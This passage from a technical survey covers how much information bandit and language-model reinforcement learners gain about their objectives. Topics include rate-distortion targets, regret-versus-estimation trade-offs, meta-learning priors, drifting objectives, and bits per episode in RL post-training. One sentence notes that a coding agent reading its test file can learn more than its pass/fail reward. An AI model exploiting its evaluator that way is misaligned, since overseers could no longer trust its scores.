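A designer might also ask for the smallest number of bits that allows a given average loss, whatever the target. Information theorists study the same question when they compress pictures or sound with some loss of quality, and they call the answer the rate-distortion function. Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn*, apply it to learning targets:

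R(D) = the minimum of I(θ; χ) over all targets χ whose expected loss is at most D.

For the row of 16 noisy machines, R(D) is the same curve that Fano's inequality gave, and it falls fastest at first. Allowing a loss of 0.01 coins per round lowers it from 4 bits by 0.86, and allowing another 0.01 lowers it by a further 0.64. In the shop, R(0) is zero.

The standard Blahut-Arimoto algorithm can compute the best target. It alternates between two steps. The first computes how often each action is the target, averaged over the possible environments. The second recalculates the target for each environment, giving each action a probability proportional to that average frequency times e^(−β × loss). The designer only has to choose β. When β is zero, the target is the same in every environment and contains no information. As β grows, the target approaches the optimal action. In the row of 16 machines,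 setting β to 49 makes the target the best machine 90% of the time.

Arumugam and Van Roy recompute the target as the learner's beliefs change, and they use a version of IDS to pursue it. Their example is someone who wants to train a Go player using only a mobile phone and would sensibly accept a much weaker player in return for much less training. The learner's ignorance is then deliberate, because the designer has chosen which information about θ it should not seek.

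### How slowly the other estimates improve

A learner that aims for the best action picks up some knowledge of the others while searching for it, but this knowledge grows extremely slowly as the run gets longer. The Lai-Robbins bound for the noisy row is about 49 × ln T pulls of each inferior machine, and an efficient learner makes few more than that. After n pulls, the typical error of an estimated payout rate near 50% is 0.5/√n.

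| Rounds | Pulls of each inferior machine | Typical error in its estimated payout | Typical error if the learner pulled all 16 equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 451 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| 1 million | 677 | 0.019 | 0.002 |
| 100 million | 903 | 0.017 | 0.0002 |
| 1 trillion | 1,354 | 0.014 | 0.000002 |

To halve its error on an inferior machine's payout, the learner needs four times as many pulls of that machine. The number of those pulls grows only with ln T, so halving the error takes T⁴ rounds, or 10¹⁶ rounds if the learner starts from 10,000. The run in the table's last row is 100 million times as long as the run in the first, but it gives the learner only about 0.8 bits more about each inferior machine's payout. The learner estimates the best machine's payout much more accurately, with a typical error of 0.0005 after a million rounds.

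The learner knows least about the worst actions. It needs only about 25 pulls in a million rounds to rule out a machine that pays 0.1 on average. Its estimate of 0.1 then has a typical error of 0.06, so it knows the machine is bad but has only a rough idea how bad.

The same applies when the unknown is a trainer's scoring rule. Once a learner has settled on one way of answering, it gets scores almost only for answers of that kind. Unless the rule relates those scores to the scores of other answers, the learner finds out little more about how the trainer would score the others.

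### Paying for accuracy with regret

In a clinical trial, doctors want to give as many patients as possible the better treatment, but they also want to know how much better it is. Simchi-Levi and Wang (2023), in *Multi-armed Bandit Experimental Design*, show that these aims conflict. For any way of choosing between two treatments and any way of estimating the difference between them, there is a problem in which

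estimation error × √regret ≥ a constant.

The proof in *Online Appendix for “Multi-armed Bandit Experimental Design”* compares two versions of a problem that differ only in the average reward of the inferior action. The learner can detect the difference only by trying that action, and the number of tries equals the learner's regret divided by the gap between the two actions' average rewards. If the regret is small, the learner's observations look almost the same in both versions. Any estimate of the inferior action's average reward must then be wrong in at least one version by roughly the difference between its two possible values.

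With two machines that pay 0.6 and 0.5 coins on average, a learner with a regret of R coins has pulled the inferior machine 10 × R times. Its estimate of that machine's average payout has a typical error of 0.16/√R, which is 0.05 at a regret of 10 coins and 0.005 at 1,000. Making the estimate ten times as accurate therefore requires a hundred times the regret. For the error to shrink as fast as 1/√T over T pulls, as in an ordinary randomised trial, the regret must grow in proportion to T.

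Simchi-Levi and Wang also designed an algorithm that lets the experimenter choose a point on this trade-off. It first finds the better action, then keeps trying the inferior one in round t with probability proportional to 1/t^α, where α is between 0 and 1. Over n rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, regret grows like n^(1−α) and the estimation error falls like n^(−(1−α)/2). In 10,000 rounds, the second phase adds at most about 200 tries of the inferior action with α = ½, and about 10 with α = 1. They prove that each setting is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other method improves either regret or error without worsening the other.

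The experiment compared the new algorithm with a UCB algorithm and a randomised trial on two actions whose average rewards were 0.8 and −0.8. The UCB algorithm had the lowest regret. The randomised trial gave the most reliable estimates, but its regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds. Averaged over 1,000 runs, the new algorithm's estimate of the difference between the two average rewards was never more than 1% off. But the estimates from individual runs scattered more widely as α rose, so a single run could still give a poor one.

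### What the best action reveals for free

The trade-off is this strict because a learner can't learn anything about one treatment from the other's rewards. When the rewards of different actions depend on some of the same unknown quantities, a learner that plays only the best action may still learn a lot about the others. Zuo and Qin (2025), in *The Revenue Cost of Inference in Online Assortment Optimization*, work out when this happens for an online shop that can display only a few products at a time.

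In their example, a shop has three products and room to display two. Customers find each product as attractive as buying nothing. Products 1 and 2 earn 1 per sale and product 3 earns ¼. The best display is products 1 and 2, which earns ⅔ per visitor on average, because a third of visitors buy each product and a third buy nothing.

Suppose the shop always uses this display and wants to know whether product 1 would earn more on its own than product 2. It can work this out without showing either one alone. As many visitors buy product 1 as buy nothing, so the two options are equally attractive, and half the visitors would buy product 1 if it were shown alone. The same reasoning applies to product 2, and the estimates keep improving at no cost.

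The shop learns nothing about product 3, however, so it can't estimate what would happen if it added product 3 to a display of product 1. To find out, it has to show product 3 to some visitors and lose revenue. It loses ¼ per visitor if it shows product 3 with product 1, and 0.54 if it shows product 3 alone. Showing the two together gives slightly less information per visitor but almost twice as much per unit of lost revenue. Estimating the difference with a typical error of 0.01 costs about 35 units of revenue in total. As with the two treatments, halving the error quadruples the cost, to about 139.

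Zuo and Qin prove the general rule for a broad class of customer choice models. A learner can make a comparison without extra loss of reward exactly when, for small changes in the unknowns, the comparison depends only on what the best displays already reveal. Their calculations for four hotel markets, based on Expedia data, include both comparisons that meet this condition and comparisons that don't. What a near-optimal learner knows about its objective therefore depends on which parts of the objective affect the rewards of the actions it still takes.

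### Learners that value information for itself

A learner that cares only about reward has no reason to make comparisons that reduce its reward, unless the results might change which action it thinks is best. The slow growth in the table above doesn't apply to a learner that values information for its own sake, because that learner makes those comparisons anyway.

Suppose the learner with 16 machines pulls a machine at random in 1% of rounds and plays the best one otherwise. Over 100 million rounds, it pulls each inferior machine 62,500 times and estimates its payout with a typical error of 0.002, compared with 0.017 for the efficient learner. The random pulls lose about 94,000 coins, compared with about 1,400 for the efficient learner, but that is less than a thousandth of a coin per round when the best machine pays 0.6. Both learners have near-optimal policies, but the one that pulls at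 random knows the other machines' payouts about eight times as precisely. An observer who sees only that a learner earns close to the maximum can't conclude that it knows little about the objective.

Curiosity reduces an agent's reward when there is too much to be curious about. Lu and colleagues call this the "curse of curiosity" and cite an experiment in which a television showing irrelevant but complex patterns distracted a curious agent from its task. They also quote the decision theorist Ronald Howard, who remarked in 1966 that losing all your money on the stock market and having whale steak for supper give the same information if they are equally likely. A learner that counts only bits about θ would ignore pure noise, since noise carries no information about the environment. It would still give up reward to learn true facts that never affect any decision, as the second learner did in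 the shop.

How much a curious learner finds out also depends on λ, the weight it gives to each bit of information. In the shop, with λ at 0.3, it stopped with 9.5 bits of the ranking still unknown. Some gaps remain whatever the value of λ, because no amount of data can distinguish two reward functions that produce the same observations whatever the learner does.

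## What does a learner gain when one trainer sets many tasks or changes the objective?

So far, the learner has faced one fixed objective with a correct prior. When a trainer sets many tasks, the learner can learn the general preferences behind all of them.

Suppose a trainer sets a series of writing tasks. In each task the learner makes 200 attempts, and each time it writes either a short answer or a long one. The trainer's taste for each form carries over between tasks, but every task also has its own demands, so the average scores differ a little each time. The scores arise in three steps:

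1. The trainer has a general liking for each form, μ*. The learner's prior for it is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5.
2. In each task, a form has an average score θ, which varies around μ* with a standard deviation of 0.1.
3. Each attempt earns θ plus noise with a standard deviation of 1.

Statisticians call this a hierarchical model because the unknowns of the individual tasks depend on one shared unknown. The numbers match a two-action experiment in *Meta-Thompson Sampling* (Kveton, Konobeev and colleagues, 2021).

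### Learning the trainer's taste

As Hong, Kveton and colleagues (2021) explain in *Hierarchical Bayesian Bandits*, each task acts as a single noisy observation of the shared mean. If the learner tries a form N times in a task, its average score there is an observation of μ* with variance 0.1² + 1/N. Adding up the precision (1 divided by the variance) of the prior and of m such observations gives

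1/variance = 1/0.5² + m/(0.1² + 1/N).

The table shows the standard deviation of the learner's beliefs about μ* for one form, which starts at 0.5.

| Tasks completed | 1 attempt per task | 100 attempts per task | Unlimited attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.098 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.045 | 0.032 |
| 100 | 0.099 | 0.014 | 0.010 |

Repeating a single task never gets the uncertainty below 0.098, because the learner can't separate the trainer's taste from that task's peculiarities. One attempt at each of 100 tasks reduces the uncertainty as much as unlimited attempts at one.

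With 100 attempts per task, the first task gives 1.9 bits about the trainer's liking for a form, the next nine give 1.6 bits together, and the next ninety give 1.7. In the long run, each further bit takes four times as many tasks in total. Most of the improvement in prediction comes within the first ten tasks. A learner that has seen no tasks expects a form's score in the next one to lie within about 0.51 of its guess. After ten tasks this falls to 0.11, close to the 0.10 that would remain if it knew μ* exactly.

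### The cost of the shared part

Meta-Thompson sampling, the method of Kveton and colleagues, uses Thompson sampling at both levels. Before each task, the learner draws one possible value of μ* from its current beliefs. It runs ordinary Thompson sampling on the task as if that value were correct, and updates its beliefs about μ* at the end. For m tasks of n rounds with K actions, noise σ and spread σ₀ between tasks, the regret is at most about

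m × √K × [√(n + Kσ²/σ₀²) − √(Kσ²/σ₀²)] + K × n² × √m,

leaving out constants and logarithms. The part proportional to m is what Thompson sampling would lose if it knew μ* from the start. In the writing example the square bracket is 5.9, against 11.6 for a learner that ignores what the tasks have in common, so knowing the trainer's taste halves this part of the bound.

The √m term is the loss from learning μ*. It grows more slowly than the number of tasks, so it eventually matters less, but with 200 rounds per task it becomes the smaller part only after about 90 million tasks. In simulations with 20 tasks, after only a few tasks the learner's losses per task approached those of a learner that knew μ*. The proof is conservative because it counts only one pull of each action per task as evidence about μ*.

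Basu (2021), in *No Regrets for Learning the Prior in Bandits*, obtained a much lower learning cost with a small change to the method. Instead of committing to one draw of μ* for a whole task, the learner averages over all the values it still considers possible. The proof splits the information in each observation with the chain rule:

I(θ; observation) ≤ I(μ*; observation) + I(θ; observation | μ*).

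The square root of a sum is at most the sum of the square roots, so the regret splits in the same way. The Cauchy-Schwarz step from the basic theorem then gives

Regret ≤ √(Γ × m × n × I(μ*; D)) + Σ_s √(Γ × n × I(θ_s; D_s | μ*, earlier tasks)) + smaller terms,

where D is the whole history, D_s is the history of task s, and Γ limits the ratio of squared regret to information about θ. For linear rewards with d features, the cost of learning μ* grows like √(dmn) and the cost of the individual tasks like m√(dn). After 100 tasks the shared part is about a tenth of the rest, apart from constants and logarithms.

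The information is split just as unevenly. With 100 attempts at each form in every task, 100 writing tasks give the learner roughly 10 bits about the trainer's general taste and 100 bits about the peculiarities of individual tasks. After 10,000 tasks, the figures are 17 and 10,000.

Basu's guarantee for linear rewards also requires the learner to begin every task by trying d different actions. Without this, a learner that prefers short answers might hardly ever write a long one, and its estimate of how much the trainer likes long answers could stop improving. With one forced attempt per task, as in the first column of the table, that estimate would be about seven times less precise after 100 tasks than if the learner had written 100 long answers per task.

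In the two-action experiment, Basu's version lost about 30% less than meta-Thompson sampling. In a linear problem with more varied tastes, it lost less than a third as much. These gains depend on the tasks being alike. Kveton and colleagues found that the methods perform similarly once the spread between tasks is nearly as wide as the initial uncertainty about μ*.

For many-step episodes, Zhou, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Prior-Aligned Meta-RL*, assume that the value of each action in each state is a weighted sum of known features. The weights differ between tasks but come from one normal distribution. If the learner knows the spread of that distribution and must learn only its mean, its bound becomes better than that of a learner without a shared prior after roughly L² tasks, where L is the number of steps per episode. For 20 steps, that is about 400 tasks. If the learner must also estimate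 the spread, the number of tasks needed rises to roughly N²L², where N is the number of episodes per task. For 20 steps and 100 episodes, that is about 4 million tasks. Their algorithm widens the estimated spread because a prior that is too narrow would make the learner overconfident.

### What the shared part says about the trainer

In the writing example, μ* is the average of the trainer's reward functions, which may differ from what the trainer wants. Suppose the trainer doesn't care about length, but every scoring rule favours long answers by 0.3 points. More tasks will make the learner more certain of this 0.3-point bonus. Errors that vary from one reward function to the next average out over many tasks, but the learner can't distinguish an error that all the reward functions share from one of the trainer's preferences.

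The learner also needs to know a lot about how the tasks arise. The theorems of Kveton and colleagues and of Basu assume that tasks are independent draws from one distribution, that the learner knows when a new task begins, and that it knows the noise, the spread between tasks and the prior for μ*. Hong and colleagues prove bounds for tasks that run in parallel as well as in sequence, but still assume known variances. Only in their experiments do they estimate the variances from past data. A trainer who sets a hundred similar coding tasks and then asks for a poem breaks the assumption of independent draws. The learner's estimate of μ* may then be precise but of little help with the poem.

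### What a wrong prior costs

A prior estimated from earlier tasks is never exactly right. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, measure the error by the total variation distance ε, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two priors give to any event. If the average rewards of the actions differ by at most B, Thompson sampling with the wrong prior earns at most

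2 × n² × ε × B

less over n rounds than it would with the right one.

The proof compares two learners that differ only in their priors. Averaged over the histories they might see, their posteriors differ by at most 2ε, so in any round they choose different actions with probability at most about 2ε. Over n rounds, the two runs diverge with probability at most 2nε, and a run that diverges can lose at most nB.

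With ε = 0.001 and B = 1, the limit is 0.2 over 10 rounds and 20 over 100. From 500 rounds on, it is no better than the trivial limit of 1 per round. For problems with many more actions than rounds, Simchowitz and colleagues construct priors that cause a loss of about n²ε/2, so their limit is at most four times too high in the worst case.

A wrong prior matters less in a long run, provided it gives the truth some probability. In the row of 16 noisy machines, suppose a tip gives machine 3 a 90% chance of being the best, and the tip is wrong. After about 110 pulls of machine 3, the learner's confidence in it falls to even odds, at a cost of 11 coins. If the learner had 99.9% confidence in the tip, this would take about 340 pulls and cost 34 coins. A learner that considered the tip certain would keep pulling machine 3 and lose a tenth of a coin per round forever.

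The number of tasks needed to learn a prior to within ε grows like 1/ε². To keep the loss per task constant, ε has to shrink like 1/n², where n is the length of each task, so the guarantee requires 16 times as many tasks when n doubles. For normal rewards and K actions, the number of tasks also grows like K⁴ if the correlations between actions are unknown, and like K² if they are known.

Learning the correlations between rewards can help a learner earn more. In one experiment, a learner faced six actions in two groups of three, where actions in the same group had similar rewards, and each task lasted 10 rounds. After 5,000 exploratory tasks, a learner that had estimated both the averages and the correlations nearly matched one that knew the true prior. A learner that had estimated only the averages levelled off at a lower reward. Knowing which of a trainer's tastes go together helps because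 one score then gives information about several kinds of answer.

A better prior doesn't make up for a method that never gathers the right evidence. Another experiment had 16 possible tasks, four of which together came up 90% of the time, and four special actions that gave little reward but helped identify the current task. Learning these frequencies lowers the uncertainty at the start of a task from 4 bits to 2.6. Thompson sampling learned to try the best actions for the four common tasks but never used a special action, just as it never pulls the printing machine. The knowledge gradient learned to start with the special action that almost always revealed the task, and did much better.

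### Starting from earlier data

Data collected before the first round works like a tip. On average over that data, the basic regret bound becomes

√(Γ × [H(A*) − I(A*; earlier data)] × T).

Suppose someone labels the 16 machines in binary and asks a rater four yes-or-no questions, one for each digit of the best machine's number. A rater who is right 90% of the time provides 0.53 bits per answer, or 2.1 of the 4 bits in total. Over 10,000 rounds, this lowers the bound from 471 coins to 322. A rater who is right 60% of the time provides 0.03 bits per answer, which lowers the bound only to 464.

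The learner has to know which rater is answering. If it mistakes the weaker rater for the stronger one, it will give the machine indicated by the four answers a 66% chance of being the best, when the correct probability is 13%. It then has a wrong prior of the kind described above.

Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, builds a model of rater competence into the learner for this reason. The warmPref-PS method starts from stored preferences by raters of varying competence, then continues with posterior sampling on a linear problem. Agnihotri reports that it reduces regret significantly. A related method, PSPL, extends this approach to many-step tasks in which the learner sees only which of two attempts someone preferred. In both cases, the earlier data helps with the trainer's aims only to the extent that the raters share them.

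### An objective that keeps moving

A trainer may also change what they want partway through. Min and Russo (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning*, study environments that change at random over time, so that the best action follows a path with one entry for each round. The entropy of this path over T rounds, divided by T, is its entropy rate. It measures how much new uncertainty about the best action arises per round. Their theorem is that

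average regret per round ≤ √(Γ × entropy rate).

The proof adds one step to the proof for a fixed objective. The information a round gives about the current best action is at most the information it gives about the whole path of best actions, and by the chain rule these amounts sum to at most the path's entropy. If the best action never changes, the path's entropy is H(A*), so the entropy rate is H(A*)/T and the bound reduces to the original one.

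If, in each round, the best of the 16 noisy machines has a small chance δ of swapping places with one of the others, chosen at random, the entropy rate is about δ × (1 + ln(15/δ)) nats.

| Average time between changes | New uncertainty per 1,000 rounds | Bound on the average loss per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 rounds | 15.3 bits | 0.29 coins |
| 10,000 rounds | 1.9 bits | 0.10 coins |
| 100,000 rounds | 0.22 bits | 0.035 coins |
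| 1 million rounds | 0.025 bits | 0.012 coins |

A wrong pull loses only a tenth of a coin, so the bound is uninformative in the top two rows. When changes come every 1,000 rounds, no learner can follow them all, because each pull reveals at most 0.0073 bits. That gives at most 7.3 bits in 1,000 pulls, and identifying each change takes 15.3. Only 3.9 of those 15.3 bits specify which machine took over, and the rest specify when.

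This bound, unlike the one for a fixed objective, doesn't fall as the run gets longer. Min and Russo prove that this is unavoidable in some problems. If the best of K actions changes every τ rounds on average, with τ at least K, there is a problem in which every learner keeps losing at least a constant times √(K/τ) per round.

Knowledge of a changing objective has a similar limit. Suppose the trainer's average score for one kind of answer drifts by about 0.01 per round, and the learner sees one score of that kind each round, with noise of 1. If the average were fixed, the typical error in the learner's estimate would be 0.01 after 10,000 rounds. With the drift, the error levels off at about 0.1 after a few hundred rounds, because by then old scores go out of date about as fast as new ones arrive.

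### Which changes matter

The entropy rate reflects only changes in which action is best. In one simulation, Min and Russo gave two actions a shared component that changed quickly and individual components that changed about five times more slowly. The rewards fluctuated a lot, but in the run they plotted the best action changed only five times in 1,000 rounds. The learners' losses depended on how fast the individual components changed and hardly at all on how fast the shared one did. A trainer who becomes stricter about every answer by the same amount therefore doesn't make the learner's choice harder.

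Predictable changes also require little extra learning. If a trainer wants summaries in the morning and code in the afternoon, the best action changes twice a day, but the changes add no uncertainty for a learner that knows the schedule.

Min and Russo give the example of a news website with 25 places for articles. In data from Yahoo, an article stayed up for 17.9 hours on average, so in their model some article is replaced about every 43 minutes. Most new articles aren't the best one available, though, and the best article changes only about every 10 hours.

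When the best action changes too fast to follow, a learner does better with a more stable target. Suppose each action's reward has a permanent part and a part that changes completely every round. Ordinary Thompson sampling keeps exploring to find the current best action, although that information is out of date by the next round. A version that aims for the action with the best permanent part eventually settles on one. Similarly, a learner with a moody trainer should try to find out what the trainer likes on average. Min and Russo prove that the regret relative to any such target depends on how much information per round the learner needs to follow it.

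*Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (2022) proposes a different remedy, which is to make the sequence of future rewards the learning target instead of the current best action. Information then counts only if it helps predict those rewards. The paper also measures regret against a different benchmark.

Min and Russo's learner has to know the random process by which the environment changes, including how fast. They suggest that a company could estimate this process from the thousands of A/B tests it has already run, which amounts to learning a prior across tasks. They also show that similar guarantees are possible when an adversary chooses the changes, as long as the best action changes only a limited number of times. That proof shows that a suitable learner exists but doesn't provide a way to build it.

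## What do language-model training runs show about bits per episode?

Developers usually build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge collection of text. In post-training, developers refine it, often by giving it problems whose answers a program can check and rewarding the attempts that pass. Each attempt is an episode, and a pass/fail reward can reveal at most 1 bit about the reward function, even if the model wrote thousands of tokens. This kind of training has made models much better at mathematics, even though 1 bit per episode looks like far too little to teach it.

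### One number per episode

Much of this training uses policy-gradient methods, which compute an update G = S × Adv after each attempt. S is the change to the model's weights that would make the attempt more likely, and Adv, the advantage, is how much better or worse than expected the attempt scored.

S has one entry for every weight, so an update can contain billions of numbers. But the model wrote its attempt before anyone scored it. Given the training history, S therefore carries no information about the reward function R, which can affect the update only through Adv. Thinking Machines turns this into a bound:

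I(G; R | history) ≤ I((S, Adv); R | history) = I(Adv; R | S, history) ≤ H(Adv).

The first step uses the data processing inequality. The second uses the chain rule to drop S, and the third holds because no variable can carry more information than its own entropy. If Adv takes one of B values, the update carries at most log₂ B bits.

The argument set off a dispute on Twitter, which the blog post *sft v rl* (2025) summarises. Dimitris Papailiopoulos and Aryaman Arora discussed whether such a long update must carry more information than a single number. The post argues that multiplying a number by a vector adds no information about the correct answer if the vector doesn't depend on that answer.

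Developers often use GRPO, in which the model makes several attempts at the same problem and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. A group of K pass/fail attempts reveals at most K bits, and often much less. Suppose a problem has one right answer and the attempts give M different answers. Either one of those answers is right or none is, so the rewards can form only M + 1 patterns and carry at most log₂(M + 1) bits. For such a problem, 32 attempts therefore reveal at most about 5 bits rather than 32.

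The bound assumes that the attempt itself reveals nothing about the reward function. A coding agent that reads its test file breaks this assumption and may learn far more from the file than from its final pass-or-fail result.

### Counting the bits in whole runs

Thinking Machines applies the argument to one of its own runs, in which a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems. At 1 bit per attempt, the run could yield at most 320,000 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question. Its 5.3 million episodes could yield at most 5.3 million bits. If each question had a single right answer, the group limit would lower these maximums to about 50,000 and 1.4 million bits.

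If training supplies so little information, a small update should be able to hold all of it. Thinking Machines tested this with LoRA, a method that freezes each weight matrix W and trains only a small correction to it:

W′ = W + γBA.

B and A are thin matrices, γ is a fixed scale, and the rank is the number of columns in B. At rank 1, the correction for Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's model with about 8 billion weights, has 3 million trainable parameters. Earlier work found that neural networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, so the correction could hold about 6 million bits, almost 20 times the information available from the mathematics run.

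The researchers chose Llama for the main tests because the Qwen models' pretraining data is known to have improved their mathematics, which makes it harder to measure the effect of reinforcement learning. On two mathematics datasets, rank-1 LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as training all the weights. On a larger and harder dataset, a Qwen model's learning curves were almost identical for every LoRA rank and for full training when each used its best learning rate.

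This result is consistent with the 1-bit ceiling but is a weak test of it. Even if the model had learned 10 bits from every attempt, the total of 3.2 million bits would still have fitted in the rank-1 correction. Thinking Machines also predicted that low-rank LoRA could reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero's results, but its experiments didn't test this.

### Bits per token

The philosopher Toby Ord compares these amounts with pretraining in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Once the model has learned a good deal, the next token is fairly predictable, so it supplies about 3 bits by Ord's estimate. A reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it receives a pass or fail, so it gets less than 0.0001 bits per token. On a long software task it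 might write a million tokens, which would put the figure below a millionth of a bit per token.

Ord checks the figure of 3 bits per token against GPT-4, which he estimates has roughly 10¹² parameters and 10¹³ tokens of training data. Counting each parameter as about 30 bits gives 3 bits of storage per token, but a parameter can't usefully store that much. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained a small model on random token sequences, which it could predict only by memorizing them, and measured about 4 bits per parameter. At that rate, GPT-4 could hold only about 0.4 bits per training token, which is still about 4,000 times the per-token ceiling for a 10,000-token episode.

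Low pass rates widen the gap further because they reduce the information in each reward. If each tenfold rise in the pass rate takes about the same amount of computation, as the power laws of pretraining suggest, then a learner that starts at one success in 100,000 needs four such rises to reach one in ten. Until then, each attempt gives it at most 0.47 bits on average.

Ord cautions that these figures are upper limits, and that a model may learn much less than its data allows in either kind of training. Much of the information in pretraining text also has little value, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. Ord suggests that reinforcement learning still works so well because it teaches narrow skills in depth, while pretraining teaches a little about everything. If so, gains from reinforcement learning would spread less to other tasks than gains from pretraining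 did. The essay doesn't test this hypothesis with measurements.

### Training 13 numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, looked for the smallest update that still works. Their method, TinyLoRA, recombines the strongest directions of each frozen weight matrix using fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only the coefficient on each random matrix, and many layers can share the same few coefficients.

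The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GSM8K, a set of 7,500 math word problems. The model went through the set three times, making four attempts at each problem each time. An attempt passed only if its final answer exactly matched the reference answer. For comparison, the researchers also trained the model by supervised learning, in which it learns to predict written solutions token by token.

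| Numbers trained | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Accuracy after supervised learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

The 13 trained numbers, at 16 bits each, take up 208 bits (26 bytes). Everything else in the trained model is either frozen weights or fixed random matrices, so by the data processing inequality, the model can't retain more than 208 bits about the reward function from training. The run produced 7,500 × 4 × 3 = 90,000 pass/fail rewards, which could carry at most about 72,000 bits at a pass rate of 76% or more. The model therefore retained less than 0.3% of that maximum.

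The 208 bits are too few to store answers to the 7,500 problems, which would take 36 times as much space even at 1 bit each. Whatever the model learned must therefore apply to many problems at once. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and that training changed only its style, for example by making it write longer solutions.

The size of the gain depends on the baseline, and the paper gives two. A table of further results lists the untrained 7B model at 88.2% on GSM8K and a smaller 3B model at 76.0%. In that table, training 13 numbers raises the 7B model to 91.8%, a gain of 3.6 points instead of 15. These runs used harder training problems, and the baselines came from another research group, so differences in setup may explain part of the discrepancy. Prompt format can have a large effect. For example, *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports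 that the official chat format sharply lowered the scores of two Qwen base models. Training 13 numbers produced larger gains on four of the five harder tests than on GSM8K. It raised average accuracy across all six tests from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% when all the weights were trained.

The result also depends on information beyond the 208 bits. The researchers tried seven learning rates for each update size and kept the best, which can add up to 2.8 bits that came from comparing finished runs, not from the rewards within one. They also chose other settings, such as how many directions to keep, by trying several. These choices add little information compared with the frozen model, whose 7.6 billion parameters contain nearly all of its information about arithmetic and English. Results depend heavily on which model is used. Llama barely improved with fewer than five trained numbers,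 and in general needed about ten times as many as Qwen for the same performance.

### What a run stores in the weights

Tan and colleagues measured stored information directly. They trained a LoRA adapter with 2.2 million parameters on 2,000 three-digit additions, once by supervised learning and once with GRPO. Accuracy rose from 77% to about 94% with either method. They then measured how much better each model predicted the answers to its training problems than the answers to new ones, and subtracted the same gap in control models trained on other sums. Supervised learning had stored about 193 bits specific to the training examples, and GRPO had stored about 57 after receiving 48,000 rewards. The measure leaves out general skill at addition, so the 57 bits are only part of what the model learned.

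A second experiment hid secrets in the training data, such as a random two-digit code for a made-up user. Each code contains 6.6 bits. Supervised learning stored 92% of this information, and GRPO stored none. Even for a code that appeared 64 times in the data, the model's 1,536 guesses matched it at most ten times. None of its guesses matched an eight-digit code. GRPO could store the answers to additions because the model already gave the right answer most of the time, and a reward reinforced the whole answer. The 1-bit limit restricts how much a model can learn about an answer it rarely gives, but not how strongly training can reinforce an answer it often gives.

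Few stored bits also make it easier to predict how a model will do on new problems. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, prove that accuracy on new problems of the same kind is unlikely to fall below accuracy on m training problems by more than roughly

√(C × ln 2 / (2m)),

where C is the size of the compressed update in bits. A short update can't memorise many problems, so good results on a large training set must reflect something general. With about 456,000 mathematics problems, an update of 6,000 bits would give a margin of about 7 points. This is close to the margin of 7 to 8 points that the paper reports for mathematics, programming and general knowledge.

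To get such small updates, Zhu and colleagues first trained a larger LoRA correction by reinforcement learning, then trained a TinyLoRA version to imitate it token by token. The small version kept 84% to 97% of the larger one's performance. It also earned about 10% more reward in training than a small version trained directly on pass/fail results for the same number of steps. Direct training at this size was therefore limited at least partly by how little information the rewards provided, since the same few parameters could represent a better solution.

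### Why a few bits can go a long way

The bits in a written solution cover the author's choice of words, layout and notation as well as the reasoning, and a learner that predicts every token has to account for all of them. A pass/fail reward depends only on whether the attempt succeeded. Morris and colleagues offer this difference as the reason supervised learning does badly with tiny updates, which fill up with irrelevant detail.

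The same information can also produce different results depending on how a learner uses it. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, an anonymous submission to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, compares two ways of training a model to write summaries from people's preferences. One trains the model directly on the preferences, while the other fits a reward model to them and uses it to rank new summaries that the language model writes. The second method can't add information about people's preferences and may lose some. Yet with a 1.4-billion-parameter model and GPT-4o as the judge, its summaries beat human-written ones in 56.1% of comparisons, against 49.7% for direct training. The paper's explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A learner that considers only policies that are best under some simple rule for judging summaries has fewer policies to choose between,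 so it needs less data.

Pretraining greatly narrows the choice of policy, so rewards have little uncertainty left to remove. A model that can already solve a problem in several ways may need only a few bits to settle on the one that works most often.

Experiments with random rewards show how much the starting model can contribute. Rewards assigned by coin toss carry no information about which answers are correct, yet *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that training with them raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the MATH-500 test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Other model families improved little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on a newer test.

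The review lists three competing explanations. Part of the training algorithm may amplify habits the model already has, such as reasoning in code. The model may have seen the test in pretraining, since it could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, while a Llama model completed 3.8%. The third is that strong models improve in this way whatever their family. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) add in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* that, with random rewards, a narrow set of mathematics prompts can reinforce the good answers a model already tends to give, while a broad set makes its output more random and its performance worse. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) likewise treats random-reward training as a way to bring out abilities a model already has.

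A rise in test scores is therefore a poor measure of how much a model has learned about its reward function. A model trained with random rewards learned nothing from them about which answers were correct, but its score on one test still rose almost three-quarters as much as with rewards for correct answers.

### When the model almost never succeeds

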